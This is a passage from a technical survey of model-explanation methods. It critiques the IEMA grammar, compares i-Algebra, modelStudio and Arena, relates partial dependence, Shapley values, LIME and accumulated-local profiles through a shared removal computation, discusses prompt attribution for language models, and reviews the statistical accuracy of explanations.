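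The partial-dependence profile shows that the pattern is general, with predicted value falling about fivefold as age increases. But this curve keeps every player's skills fixed, and Baniecki and colleagues suspect that younger players are less skilled. They therefore compare it with the average value at each age in the original data, where skills vary with age. This resembles the earlier comparison between partial dependence and local dependence. Permutation importance ranks reactions, age and ball control as the three most important features for the model as a whole.

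We can derive this sequence from the start symbol by replacing one placeholder at a time. *Explanation* becomes *instance explanation*, which becomes instance parts followed by *after instance parts*. The choice of age adds a ceteris-paribus profile and the placeholder *after instance profile*, and the next three steps all grow from that placeholder. After the scatter plot, four placeholders remain:

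*after data profile* + *after model profile* + *after instance profile* + *after instance parts*

Replacing everything except *after instance parts* with nothing returns the analysis to the point before age was chosen. Permutation importance can then follow, and replacing the last two placeholders with nothing completes the sequence.

A parse tree records these replacements. Here it shows that permutation importance follows up the attribution, not the scatter plot that came just before it. This reading seems sensible because both methods rank the features, one for Ronaldo and the other across all players.

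### Adding an explainer

The table of methods leaves out some explainers from earlier sections, including local-dependence profiles. Adding local dependence takes only one new terminal, as another option under model profile, and no other rule has to change. It could then appear wherever partial dependence can. RHALE and A2D2E could be added in the same way.

As in DALEX, methods that are interchangeable in form may still measure different things. In the footballer example, an accumulated-local profile would have been just as valid as partial dependence, and might have been the better choice if skills correlate strongly with age.

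A method that does not fit any cell takes more work. For example, a profile for a pair of features requires the analyst to choose two features, but the current rules allow only one choice before each new profile.

### What the rules exclude

Some of the grammar's restrictions are hard to justify. An instance explanation must begin with an attribution, so a ceteris-paribus profile cannot come first. Yet a doctor may only want to know how a patient's predicted risk would change if blood pressure were 160 instead of 130, and the profile shows this without an attribution.

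An attribution also cannot appear twice in the same analysis, because instance parts occur only in the rule that begins an instance explanation. Anyone who wants to compare break-down shares with Shapley values has to start a second analysis. The rules therefore cannot generate, as a single analysis, the sequence used in Baniecki and colleagues' own user study, in which participants saw a break-down attribution, a ceteris-paribus profile, Shapley values and another ceteris-paribus profile.

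An analysis that starts with the model can never reach an instance. Suppose permutation importance shows that a model depends heavily on a suspicious feature. To see how that feature affected a particular person's prediction, the analyst again has to start a new analysis.

The grammar also has no terminals for model performance or residuals, although Baniecki and colleagues list performance metrics among model explanations. Of the four questions that DALEX has functions for, the grammar covers only the two about parts and profiles. Leaving out residuals is a serious omission, because they gave reason to distrust the prediction for Ronaldo in Biecek's earlier footballer example. The grammar has no terminal for comparing models either, so it cannot express the comparison of the forest with the linear model for Warsaw apartments.

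In other respects the rules allow too much. They don't take into account which feature the analyst chose, so a histogram of height could follow a profile for age. They also allow 50 histograms in a row after a ceteris-paribus profile. Most importantly, they don't indicate which of the permitted steps is worth taking. If an attribution covers 40 features, for example, all 40 are equally valid choices for the next step.

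In a data explanation, a histogram can follow one scatter plot or three, but not two, which looks like a mistake. This happens because the placeholder alternates between *after data profile*, which allows a histogram, and *after data parts*, which does not.

### A finite diagram would be enough

The rules are also simpler than their context-free form suggests. A context-free grammar is necessary when a placeholder can reappear with symbols on both sides of it, as when S becomes aSb in the small example. Each replacement adds one a on the left and one b on the right, so every finished sequence has one more a than b. Checking a long sequence requires counting, and the count has no upper limit.

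In the IEMA grammar, by contrast, a placeholder that leads back to itself always does so at the right-hand end of a rule. For example, *after instance parts* can reappear only as the last item in its own replacement. The only indirect loop is between *after data parts* and *after data profile*, and there too the placeholder always comes last. Repeating a loop therefore adds nothing to the right of the placeholder, so there is nothing to count.

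Computer scientists call a language of this kind regular. We can check any of its sequences by following arrows in a finite diagram, remembering only the current position. A diagram with ten positions is enough for instance explanations if methods from the same cell share an arrow. This follows directly from the published rules.

It also fits how the project presents the idea. The paper's table of methods is already a graph, and Biecek explains in *modelStudio and The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis* that its edges show which methods can complement each other. Software developers could build on a diagram like this without writing a parser.

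The context-free rules do provide one thing the diagram lacks, a parse tree that links each explanation to the one it follows up. But the rules do not always determine a single tree. If a partial-dependence profile follows a ceteris-paribus profile and a histogram comes next, the histogram could follow up either profile, because both *after model profile* and *after instance profile* allow a data distribution. Software would have to record separately which one the analyst had in mind.

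### Comparison with the grammar of graphics

Baniecki and colleagues name *The Grammar of Graphics*, a book by the statistician Leland Wilkinson, as one inspiration for their grammar. Wilkinson's grammar describes a single chart as a combination of components, such as data, scales, coordinates and shapes. Changing one component gives a different chart. For instance, a stacked bar becomes a pie chart in polar coordinates. People can use the grammar this way to build charts that nobody has named yet.

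The IEMA grammar describes how one chart can follow another and treats each explainer as a single unit. For example, it allows partial dependence to follow a ceteris-paribus profile, but doesn't express that partial dependence is the average of such profiles. Users can therefore arrange existing explainers in new sequences, but can't derive new explainers from the grammar.

### An algebra of explanations

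Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2021), in *i-Algebra*, take an approach closer to the grammar of graphics. Their system is for neural networks, mainly ones that classify images, and it has five basic operators. They define these in general terms and give an implementation based on Shapley values:

| Operator | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Identity | Attribution for one input, compared with a reference input |
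| Projection | Attribution within a chosen part of the input, with everything else set to the reference |
| Selection | Attribution at a chosen layer of the network |
| Join | Weighted average of the attributions for two inputs |
| Anti-join | Two attributions, each using the other input as its reference |

Users combine the operators in a language that resembles SQL, the standard language for querying databases. For example, one query can apply selection and projection to show which pixels matter within a chosen window at a chosen layer.

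Queries have restrictions too. The order of selection and projection must not change the result, and a query cannot combine join with anti-join. The main difference from IEMA is that a combined query produces a new explanation, whereas an IEMA sequence only places existing explanations one after another.

Most of the operators would also work on tabular data. An anti-join of two footballers would use one player as the reference for the other and show which features account for the difference between their predicted values. The selection operator is not model-agnostic, because it cuts the network off at the chosen layer and retrains the connections from there to the output.

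Some of the definitions are questionable. For example, Zhang and colleagues intend join to highlight features that matter for both inputs, but it averages each feature's two shares. A feature with shares of 10 and 0 therefore gets 5, which is higher than the 4 for a feature with shares of 4 and 4.

Anti-join can also compare two models on the same input, which the IEMA grammar cannot do. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as the difference between a feature's contributions to the two predictions, but their printed formula subtracts the second model's output without the feature from the first model's output with it. If the two models were identical, the difference in contributions would be zero, but the formula would return the feature's ordinary Shapley value.

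They tested the system on three tasks with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. In one task, two networks disagreed about an image and people had to decide which was right. Those who saw an anti-join of the two models were around 30% more accurate than those who saw a separate attribution for each. The paper's introduction also reports that they were 29% faster, but its results section reports no significant change in time.

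In another task, people looked for images that someone had altered to fool both the network and its explanation. Looking at several layers and windows increased accuracy by about 26%, but the average time per image rose from 60 to 304 seconds. In the third task, people reviewed training images that an automatic tool for finding tampered data had misclassified. They judged 58.6% correctly, not much better than chance.

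The results are encouraging for the first two tasks, but they give little evidence about whether people can compose useful queries themselves because, as Baniecki and colleagues point out, participants had to use one specific query for each task.

### modelStudio and Arena

Baniecki and Biecek built the IEMA grammar on modelStudio, an R package they released in 2019. According to *modelStudio* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023), one line of code turns a model into an interactive web page. The page has panels for different explanations, each with a short description. Users can switch between instances and features through menus, and can open the page without R or a server.

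The package can calculate all the charts in advance because there are finitely many of them, even though people can view them in infinitely many sequences. For a model with 13 features and ten instances, using one method from each cell produces 181 charts: 10 attributions, 130 ceteris-paribus profiles, 13 partial-dependence profiles, 13 scatter plots, 13 histograms, one importance chart and one correlation chart.

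Users can arrange modelStudio's panels as they like, so they don't have to follow the grammar's order. Since version 3.1.2, the page's creator has also been able to choose which charts are open at the start. This flexibility removes some of the restrictions described above, and it means the grammar works more as a menu of related charts than as a set of rules.

Arena, by Piotr Piątyszek and Biecek, adds model comparison, which the grammar lacks. The ArenaR tutorial loads three models of survival on the Titanic (a random forest, a boosted model and a linear model) and three passengers. For each model, Arena shows feature importance and either partial-dependence or accumulated-local profiles. For each passenger, it shows break-down attributions, Shapley values and ceteris-paribus profiles. R calculates the charts as users request them in live mode, and beforehand in serverless mode.

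Baniecki and colleagues compared eight tools on whether they explain instances, explain models, explore data, and are interactive, automated and customisable. Only three met all six criteria: modelStudio and Arena, which are the group's own software, and the What-If Tool, which analyses models with little programming.

Neither R package has had much development recently. The latest release of *modelStudio* was in February 2023, and the last activity in its code repository was that August. The package still passes the automatic checks of CRAN, the main archive for R packages, so people can install and use it normally. It had about 6,300 downloads in the year to October 2026, according to R Observatory.

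According to RDocumentation, users of fastml, a newer package, can choose the "studio" method in its fastexplain function to get a modelStudio dashboard for their model.

Arena's R package, *arenar* (Piątyszek and Biecek, 2020), has done worse. It never got beyond version 0.2.0 on CRAN, which removed it on 12 October 2026 because its maintainers had not corrected problems despite reminders. Old versions remain available in the archive.

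### Choosing the next explanation

More recent work addresses the question that the IEMA rules leave open, which is what should come next. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) proposes four principles for choosing an explanation to go with an existing one:

- Novelty: it should add information.
- Granularity: it can give a broader or more detailed view.
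- Non-redundancy: it should not repeat too much of what the user has already seen.
- Coherency: the two explanations should share enough context for people to connect them.

The IEMA grammar allows a box plot of age straight after a histogram of age, but this would go against the non-redundancy principle. Each step in the footballer example adds something new, but the last is less coherent because it moves from the relationship between age and value to the importance of every feature. These principles require judgement, so software cannot apply them as mechanically as it applies a production rule.

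*Explanation Navigator* chooses explanations based on what the user wants to find out. The system, introduced in 2026, shows an applicant's feature values and predicted score beside an explanation, and users can ask questions in a conversation panel. If the current explanation cannot support the conclusion a user wants to draw, the system adds one that can, keeps the original on screen, and describes how the two are related. For instance, a user who tried to use an attribution to predict the effect of changing a feature would need something like a ceteris-paribus profile.

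*Human--AI Interactions as First-Class Data*, another 2026 proposal, defines a formal language for recording how people work with AI systems. Its grammar specifies what a record of one interaction contains but doesn't restrict the order of interactions. A trajectory is any ordered series of interactions, linked by information such as times, users and the problem the users were working on. Researchers could use such records to find out which explanations people look at next, and so test the IEMA rules as a hypothesis.

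## Are the explainers versions of one computation?

The IEMA grammar orders explainers but doesn't describe how their numbers are related. Many of those numbers come from one function, v(S), the average prediction when we fix the features in the set S at an instance's values. The break-down and Shapley methods both use this function.

For the running example, f(x1, x2) = (x1 + 1)x2 at (1, 1), marginal averaging gives four values:

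| Features fixed | What remains to average | v(S) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | (x1 + 1)x2 | 1/3 |
| x1 | 2x2 | 0 |
| x2 | x1 + 1 | 1 |
| Both | Nothing | 2 |

Several explainers can be read off this table:

- **Partial dependence.** The height of a feature's profile at the instance's own value is v of that feature alone. The profiles for x1 and x2 are 0 and z, so at z = 1 their heights are 0 and 1.
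- **Ceteris-paribus profiles.** The average height of the instance's profile over the data is v of all the other features. At (1, 1) the profile for x1 is z + 1, which averages 1, the value for x2 alone.
- **Break-down.** Each share is a difference between two values along one order. If x1 comes first, the shares are 0 − 1/3 = −1/3 and 2 − 0 = 2.
- **Shapley values.** These average such differences over all orders, as Gosiewska and Biecek prove. For x1, the average of 0 − 1/3 and 2 − 1 is 1/3.

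Once we have every value of v for an instance, we can compute the break-down shares for any order, the Shapley values and every interaction without querying the model again.

### Four stages of work

Scholbeck, Molnar and colleagues (2019), in *Sampling, Intervention, Prediction, Aggregation*, compare methods by the work they do. We choose some data, change feature values, query the model and summarise the results. The methods differ mainly in the second and fourth stages:

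| Explainer | Intervention | Aggregation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partial dependence | Set one feature to each grid value in every instance | Average at each grid value |
| Shapley values | Fix sets of features at one instance's values | Average, subtract, and take a weighted average |
| Accumulated-local profile | Set one feature to the two limits of its interval | Subtract, average within intervals, and add up |
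| LIME | Create new points around an instance | Fit a weighted simple model |
| Permutation importance | Shuffle one feature | Compute the loss and subtract the original loss |

Taking the methods apart like this makes it easier to build new ones. For example, we can set a feature to each value in turn, plot the increase in loss instead of the prediction, and average the curves over all instances. Scholbeck and colleagues call the result a partial importance curve, and its average height is the permutation importance. For x1 in the running example, the curve is z²/3 + 1/5. Replacing x1 with 0 increases the loss by 0.20 on average, and replacing it with 1 increases it by 0.53. The curve's average height is the 0.31 found earlier.

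The scheme covers every explainer in the table, but it is very loose. LIME fits only because Scholbeck and colleagues count training a surrogate model as aggregation. Almost any method that queries a model has to choose inputs, change them and summarise the outputs, so two methods can share these stages and still measure different things.

For example, they equate the standard deviation of a partial-dependence profile, a simple measure of importance, with an older measure based on the average prediction given the feature's value. The two are equal if that average is marginal, but can differ if it is conditional. In the running example, the partial-dependence profiles have standard deviations of 0 for x1 and 0.58 for x2, while conditional averaging gives 0.65 for both.

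### Three choices about removal

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, give a more precise account of attributions and importance scores. They show that 26 methods all measure what happens when a model loses access to some of its features, and that three choices define each method: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to explain, and how to summarise the results. Here are some of the combinations:

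| Method | Removal | Behaviour | Summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KernelSHAP | Marginal averaging | Prediction | Shapley value |
| Permutation importance | Marginal averaging | Average loss | Remove one feature |
| Conditional permutation | Conditional averaging | Average loss | Remove one feature |
| LOCO | Retraining | Average loss | Remove one feature |
| SAGE | Conditional averaging | Average loss | Shapley value |

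Break-down fits easily into this scheme, although it is not among the 26 methods. It removes features by marginal averaging, explains the prediction and takes differences along one order of the features. Covert and colleagues also used the scheme to create more than 60 new methods to test, by filling in some of the combinations that no existing method used.

SAGE, which divides a model's accuracy among its features, differs from conditional permutation only in its summary, but that choice can change a feature's importance. In the running example, the features duplicate each other, so conditional permutation gives both an importance of 0. With squared loss, knowing either feature removes the whole loss of 19/45, so SAGE gives each feature half of it, or about 0.21.

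The scheme does not exactly match permutation importance. It averages the predictions over the removed feature's values and then computes the loss, whereas ordinary permutation importance computes a loss for each shuffled prediction and averages the losses. With squared loss, the permutation result is larger by the variance of the shuffled predictions. In the running example, the scheme gives 0.20 for x1 and 0.53 for x2, while permutation importance gives 0.31 and 0.98.

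Covert and colleagues also prove that conditional averaging is the only removal method consistent with both the data distribution and the laws of probability. If v of x1 alone is what we expect when we know only x1, its average over x1 should equal the baseline of 1/3. The local-dependence profile, z(z + 1), averages 1/3, but the partial-dependence profile averages 0. This is a good argument if removing a feature means not knowing its value, but defenders of marginal averaging take removal to mean changing the model's inputs.

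### Separating the interactions

The removal account covers attributions and importance scores but not profiles. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) covers all three. It uses a functional decomposition, which splits a model into a baseline, a separate effect for each feature, and an interaction for each group of two or more features. Each part is the pure effect of one set of features, which is v of that set minus the pure effects of all the smaller sets inside it, including the empty one.

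In the running example, the baseline of 1/3, the pure effects of −1/3 and 2/3, and the interaction of 4/3 add up to the prediction of 2. Game theorists had independently defined the same quantities for groups of players.

An explainer that gives one number per feature then has to do something with the interactions. It can leave them out (a pure effect), divide each one equally among the features involved (a partial effect), or give each feature the whole of every interaction it takes part in (a full effect). Combined with three ways of removing features, this gives nine possible answers for (1, 1), each listed as x1, then x2:

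| Removal | Pure | Partial | Full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace with the reference (0, 0) | 0, 1 | 1/2, 3/2 | 1, 2 |
| Marginal averaging | −1/3, 2/3 | 1/3, 4/3 | 1, 2 |
| Conditional averaging | 5/3, 5/3 | 5/6, 5/6 | 0, 0 |

A feature's pure effect is its break-down share when it comes first in the order, and its full effect is its share when it comes last. The partial effects are Shapley values. Partial dependence shows pure effects across a feature's range, while permutation importance is a full effect measured on the loss instead of the prediction. So x1 can have a flat partial-dependence profile even though shuffling it increases the loss.

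Fumagalli and colleagues found a similar case in a boosted model of California house prices. They measured each effect by how much of the variation in predictions it accounted for. Median income had almost no pure effect but a strong full effect, mainly because it interacted with latitude and longitude. Someone who looked only at partial dependence could easily have dismissed median income.

An exact Shapley value takes more computation than a pure or full effect of one feature, because it requires all the values of v instead of only two. The decomposition also shows when single-feature curves summarise a model well. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, prove that if the features are independent, adding up centred partial-dependence profiles gives the best additive approximation of a model in squared error.

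### Where LIME and accumulated-local profiles fit

LIME fits an additive model to predictions, and if we describe each query only by which features it keeps, this becomes a regression on v(S). Covert and colleagues show that without a penalty for complexity, different weights produce several of the other methods. In the running example:

| Sets with positive weight | Coefficients of x1 and x2 | Result |
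| --- | --- | --- |
| At most one feature kept | −1/3, 2/3 | Pure effects |
| At most one feature removed | 1, 2 | Full effects |
| All sets, with equal weights | 1/3, 4/3 | Banzhaf values |
| All sets, with KernelSHAP's weights | 1/3, 4/3 | Shapley values |

A Banzhaf value averages a feature's contribution over all sets of the other features, giving each set equal weight. It equals the Shapley value when there are two features. With more features, the two can differ, and Banzhaf values may not add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline.

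The usual LIME software for tables does not fit this description. When it removes a numerical feature, it draws a replacement from outside the range that contains the instance's value, so the result still depends on the removed value. LIME also weights points by distance, and Fumagalli and colleagues say their framework does not fully cover such methods. If LIME uses the original feature values, it estimates slopes near the instance, which v(S) does not measure.

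Accumulated-local profiles differ more from the other explainers because they add up slopes instead of comparing average predictions. This difference doesn't show in the running example, where the centred accumulated-local profiles have heights of 1/3 and 4/3 at 1, the same as the marginal Shapley values. The match holds along the whole curve if we average each feature's Shapley values at every value of that feature, as *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* does to turn attributions into a curve.

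But this is a coincidence. For the model x1²x2 on the same data, the two methods rank the features in opposite orders. The accumulated-local heights at 1 are 2/3 for x1 and 1/3 for x2, while the Shapley values at (1, 1) are 1/3 and 2/3.

### What the shared computation settles

The IEMA grammar treats break-down, SHAP and LIME as interchangeable, but the accounts above can explain why their results differ. For the two-year-old boy on the Titanic, break-down gave second class two conflicting shares, and the Shapley value lay between them. The three numbers are just different summaries of the same values of v, so further queries could not show that one is right and the others wrong.

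We can also use the accounts to work out when explainers should agree. If the features are independent and the model is additive on the scale we are explaining, neither the kind of averaging nor the treatment of interactions can change the shares. If two packages still give different shares in that case, we should look for sampling error, different reference data or a bug. A grammar that only lists permitted steps cannot support this kind of check, but it can help an analyst choose which explainer to use next, which knowing how two explainers are related does not.

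### Removing words and passages

For a language model, a feature can be a word, a sentence or a passage of the prompt, which we remove by deleting it or replacing it with a neutral mask. Then v(S) is the model's output when only the pieces in S remain. With a fixed mask, each set needs only one query because there is nothing to average, but a query to a large language model takes far more computation than a query to a forest.

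Fumagalli and colleagues tried this on a model that scores film reviews from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" scored 0.81, against a baseline of 0.54. The word "but" had a negative pure effect but positive partial and full effects, because it interacted strongly with "bad" and "enjoyable". This makes sense, since readers give less weight to a criticism followed by "but".

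Longer prompts require shortcuts. *ContextCite* (2024) looks for the parts of a supplied text that a model relied on for a particular statement in its response. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes the procedure:

1. Split the text into sources, such as sentences.
2. Draw random masks, each of which keeps some sources and removes the others.
3. Run the model once per mask and record how probable the original response is, on the log-odds scale.
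4. Fit a linear model that predicts this number from the mask, using the lasso, a kind of regression that sets many coefficients to zero.
5. Use each source's coefficient as its score.

In the removal account's terms, this procedure applies LIME's summary to deleted text. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains the choices in steps 3 and 4. Log-odds suit a linear model better than probabilities because probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1. The lasso works because a response often depends on only a few sources, so the procedure can need fewer queries than there are sources, while removing sources one at a time would take at least one query for each.

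*ContextCite* tested this with Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on 1,000 examples from a collection of news articles and 1,000 from a question-answering data set. A source counted as relevant if removing it changed a statement's probability by a factor of at least two. Few sources met this standard, and a small number of masks was enough to fit an accurate linear model.

*AttriBoT* reduces the computation needed to remove sources one at a time, for instance by running a smaller model from the same family instead of the one we want to explain. The scores become less faithful as the substitute gets smaller.

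### When two passages work together

A linear model cannot show whether two passages depend on each other. Suppose a prompt contains passages A and B, and v is the log-odds of the response, measured from its level without either passage. In one case the answer requires both passages, and in the other either passage is enough:

| | Both needed | Either is enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| v of A alone, B alone, both | 0, 0, 4 | 4, 4, 4 |
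| Effect of removing A or B alone | 4 each | 0 each |
| Shapley values | 2 each | 2 each |
| Interaction | +4 | −4 |

A linear model fitted with equal weight on all four masks also gives each passage a score of 2 in both cases. Only the interaction can, on its own, distinguish passages that complement each other from passages that repeat each other.

Interactions are hard to compute because there are so many of them. A prompt with 1,000 pieces has 499,500 pairs, not counting larger groups. According to *ProxySPEX* (2025), an earlier framework for computing several kinds of interaction score does not work beyond about 20 features.

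*SPEX* (2025) extends the limit to about 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It writes v as a Fourier series, which for masks is a sum with one term for each set of features. In the running example, let s1 and s2 be 1 for a feature we keep and −1 for one we remove. Then

v = 5/6 + (1/6)s1 + (2/3)s2 + (1/3)s1s2.

The last term is the interaction. With 1,000 features the series has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ terms, but if nearly all of them are close to zero, a well-chosen set of masks can identify the rest. The search uses the kind of decoding algorithm that recovers messages sent over a noisy channel.

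On three data sets with long prompts, SPEX reconstructed the model's outputs for masked text up to 20% better than methods that give each feature a single score. In one of them, HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different documents, the interactions SPEX identified matched the passages people marked as relevant. SPEX also works with models whose parameters are secret, such as GPT-4o mini.

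ProxySPEX is a follow-up to SPEX. The review *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that it achieves similar faithfulness with one tenth of the calls to the language model. The review also finds the comparison with human judgements less convincing than it seems. People marked a set of words without saying which ones had to be combined, so their annotations can confirm that SPEX found the right words but not the right interactions. The review adds that researchers have tested the method on only a few data sets.

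### What masking leaves unexplained

Deleting text can create prompts unlike anything the model normally receives, like the five-room flat of 20 square metres. If we delete the sentence that introduces a person, a later "she" no longer refers to anyone. The probability of the response may drop because the prompt has become confusing, even if the deleted sentence was irrelevant to the answer.

The scores also depend on the exact response we chose to explain. If we remove a passage, the model might give the same answer in different words. The original wording would then be less probable, so the passage would get credit for the answer when it had only influenced the phrasing.

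Finally, masking measures only how a model uses its prompt. If the model learned in training that Warsaw lies on the Vistula, deleting this fact from the prompt will barely change its answer to a question about the river. The deleted sentence gets a score near zero, which correctly measures the model's reliance on it, but the scores don't show where the answer came from.

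## How accurate are the explanations?

Explanations can be misleading in several ways. A profile computed from a few hundred instances can be a poor estimate. Even a precise estimate can leave out much of what the model does, as the flat partial-dependence profile for x1 does in the running example. Two attributions for the same prediction can also contradict each other. These problems have different causes, so researchers test for them separately.

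### Four sources of error in a profile

Heiß and colleagues compare an estimated profile with the true one, which we would get by applying the same method to the real relationship between the features and the outcome, with unlimited data. At any point on the curve, the average squared error is

(model bias + estimation bias)² + model variance + estimation variance.

| Source of error | Cause |
| --- | --- |
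| Model bias | The learning algorithm tends to get the relationship wrong in the same way |
| Estimation bias | The computed curve differs, on average, from the model's own exact curve |
| Model variance | A new training set gives a different model |
| Estimation variance | Averaging over different instances gives a different curve for the same model |

An auditor describing one particular model only has to consider the two estimation errors, while a scientist who wants to learn about the world has to consider all four.

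In the running example, f(x1, x2) = (x1 + 1)x2, we know the model exactly, so only estimation variance affects the partial-dependence profile. The exact profile for x1 is zero everywhere, but the sample estimate at x1 = z is (z + 1) times the sample's average x2. That average has a standard deviation of 0.06 in random samples of 100 instances, the number DALEX uses by default, so the estimated line usually slopes slightly up or down. Using four times as many instances would halve the error.

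Heiß and colleagues prove that the estimation variance of partial dependence at a point is the variance of the individual ceteris-paribus profiles there, divided by the number of instances. If we centre the profiles first, only interactions contribute to this variance, so in an additive model a single instance gives the exact shape. Interactions are also the main source of estimation variance in accumulated-local profiles, which are more sensitive to small samples than partial dependence. Empty intervals and wide intervals add estimation bias to accumulated-local profiles.

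### Training data or held-out data?

Users disagree about which data to compute profiles on. There are usually more training data, but the model may have overfitted them. To find out which matters more, Heiß and colleagues simulated data from three known formulas and trained boosted trees and a spline model, which adds up smooth curves for single features and pairs of features. Each model had a well-tuned version and a version that deliberately overfitted, with 1,250 or 10,000 instances. They computed the profiles in three ways:

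- **Training data:** train on all the instances and compute the profile on the same ones.
- **Held-out data:** train on 80% of the instances and compute the profile on the other 20%.
- **Cross-validation:** do this five times with a different 20% held out each time, and average the five profiles.

They repeated each combination 30 times. One of the formulas was x1 + x2²/2 + x1x2, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two features. These are the average squared errors for x1 with well-tuned models and 1,250 instances:

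| Model and profile | Training data | Held-out data | Cross-validation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spline model, partial dependence | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| Spline model, accumulated-local | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| Boosted trees, partial dependence | 0.281 | 0.301 | 0.295 |
| Boosted trees, accumulated-local | 0.016 | 0.047 | 0.032 |

Held-out data gave the largest error in every row. The feared bias from using training data was negligible, even for overfitting models, but the smaller held-out sample clearly increased the error. These results favour training data over held-out data, which is the opposite of the advice for permutation importance. The difference makes sense because a profile doesn't use the outcomes, so memorising them gives a model no advantage.

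The smaller sample harmed accumulated-local profiles the most. The curves had 100 grid points, so the 250 held-out instances left only two or three per interval. With overfitting boosted trees on another formula, the variance of the accumulated-local profile for one feature rose from 1.0 on training data to 4.7 on held-out data, while the variance for partial dependence rose only from 0.09 to 0.11. Anyone with a few hundred instances should probably use far fewer than 100 intervals.

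For boosted trees, the choice of profile affected the error much more than the choice of data. Partial dependence had more than six times the error of the accumulated-local profile in every column of the table, while for the spline model both errors were small. Nearly all of the boosted trees' error was bias, and with 10,000 instances the held-out error was still 0.18. Extrapolation is the likely cause, as with Apley's tree, because boosted trees, unlike the spline model, cannot represent the true formula away from the data.

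Cross-validation helped most when models overfitted. In the same simulation, it reduced the variance of the overfitting boosted trees' partial-dependence profile for x2 from 0.23 to 0.13. But the cross-validated profile is an average over five models, so it is better suited to learning about the world than to auditing the one model a bank or hospital uses.

These simulations used two kinds of model and at most seven features. Some estimates are also rough, since the estimation variance of a few accumulated-local profiles exceeded their total variance, an impossible result.

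### Confidence intervals

*Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance* (Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues, 2023) describes a researcher who trains a random forest on 918 patients to learn how heart disease is related to age. The predicted risk rises with age, with a small bump around 55. The bump could be real, or it could disappear with a new sample of patients.

The simplest confidence interval treats the model as fixed and covers only estimation variance. To include model variance, Molnar and colleagues retrain the model m times on different parts of the data, compute a profile each time and average the results. They estimate the variance of this average as

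(1/m + c) × the variance between the m profiles,

where c is the size of the test set divided by the size of the training set. Statistics textbooks would use only 1/m, which assumes independent training sets. Here the training sets overlap, so the profiles are more alike than they would be with new data. With 15 models, each trained on 63.2% of the data, the correction makes the interval about three times as wide.

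Molnar and colleagues tested the method on linear models, single trees and random forests, using two simulated relationships. Without the correction, intervals for partial dependence that should have contained the right value 95% of the time did so only 33% to 59% of the time. With the correction, this rose to 80% to 98%. The corrected intervals for permutation importance were less reliable, containing the right value 59% to 99% of the time. Training more models does not solve the problem, because it makes the intervals narrower without adding data. Molnar and colleagues recommend training about 15 models.

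Some models have their own formula for uncertainty, but it can leave out part of the error. For a linear model of the correct form, bands from the model's formula covered the true partial-dependence profile only about 35% of the time, compared with 95% for the corrected method. The formula leaves out estimation variance, which comes from the choice of instances to average over. In a linear model, that choice moves the whole curve up or down, so centring the curve would remove this error.

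These intervals don't account for bias. The main tests used the average profile over many retrained models as the "right value", but that average can itself be wrong. For the boosted trees with 1,250 instances, the held-out partial-dependence profile for x1 had a standard deviation of about 0.11 and a bias of about 0.54, so a confidence band would have been fairly narrow and in the wrong place.

A profile can also change because the data behind it change. *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (2024) proves upper limits on how much changes in the data can alter partial-dependence and local-dependence profiles. These limits matter partly because people can deliberately manipulate explanations.

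### Rebuilding a model from its explanation

An accurately estimated profile may still say little about the model. Selbæk and Hammer measure how much it conveys by trying to rebuild the model's predictions from the explanation alone:

1. Compute one curve per feature on the training data. For SHAP and LIME, which explain single instances, group the instances by their value of the feature and average the feature's shares in each group.
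2. Centre each curve so that it averages zero.
3. For a new instance, read each curve at the instance's value, add up the readings and add the baseline.
4. Calculate how much of the variance in the model's predictions this sum reproduces on held-out data.

LIME's coefficients are slopes, so step 1 multiplies each by the distance between the instance's value and the feature's average. The procedure doesn't train a new model, which could learn things that were not in the explanation.

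Selbæk and Hammer used 13 real data sets, nine synthetic designs and four kinds of model: random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. The table gives the average score on the real data, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction and a negative score is worse than always predicting the average:

| Explanation | Original curves | Values shuffled along each curve | Each curve rescaled |
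| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.823 |
| Accumulated-local | 0.713 | −0.741 | 0.806 |
| Partial-dependence | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.762 |

The second column of scores checks that the test responds to the content of the explanation. SHAP came first and LIME last. The small difference between partial dependence and accumulated-local profiles could easily be due to chance.

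This ranking depends on correlation between features. On five synthetic designs with independent features, SHAP scored 0.005 lower than partial dependence and did worse on all five, as Selbæk and Hammer's proof about additive approximations predicts. On the real data, SHAP scored 0.096 higher and did better on 12 of the 13 data sets.

Most of SHAP's lead over partial dependence comes from differences in scale. For the last column, Selbæk and Hammer multiplied each curve by a constant chosen to fit the model's predictions, which reduced the lead to 0.018. The partial-dependence curves therefore had roughly the right shapes but the wrong scale. LIME improved even more than partial dependence because its regression shrinks the coefficients towards zero.

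Accuracy also depends on the kind of model. In a synthetic design where every pair of features had a correlation of 0.85, partial dependence scored 0.905 for forests and 0.885 for boosted trees, but only 0.623 for support vector machines and 0.541 for neural networks. Selbæk and Hammer suggest, but did not test, that smooth models extrapolate further from the values they learned. They also removed one real data set from the study because partial dependence failed so badly on its support vector machine that this case dominated the averages. The published scores may therefore overstate how reliable partial dependence is.

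### Why rebuilding is only a partial test

In the running example, an instance with both features equal to t has the prediction t² + t, and the predictions have a variance of 19/45. The four explanations give these reconstructions:

| Curves | Rebuilt prediction | Variance reproduced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partial-dependence | t + 1/3 | 79% |
| Accumulated-local | t² + t | 100% |
| SHAP, marginal averaging | t² + t | 100% |
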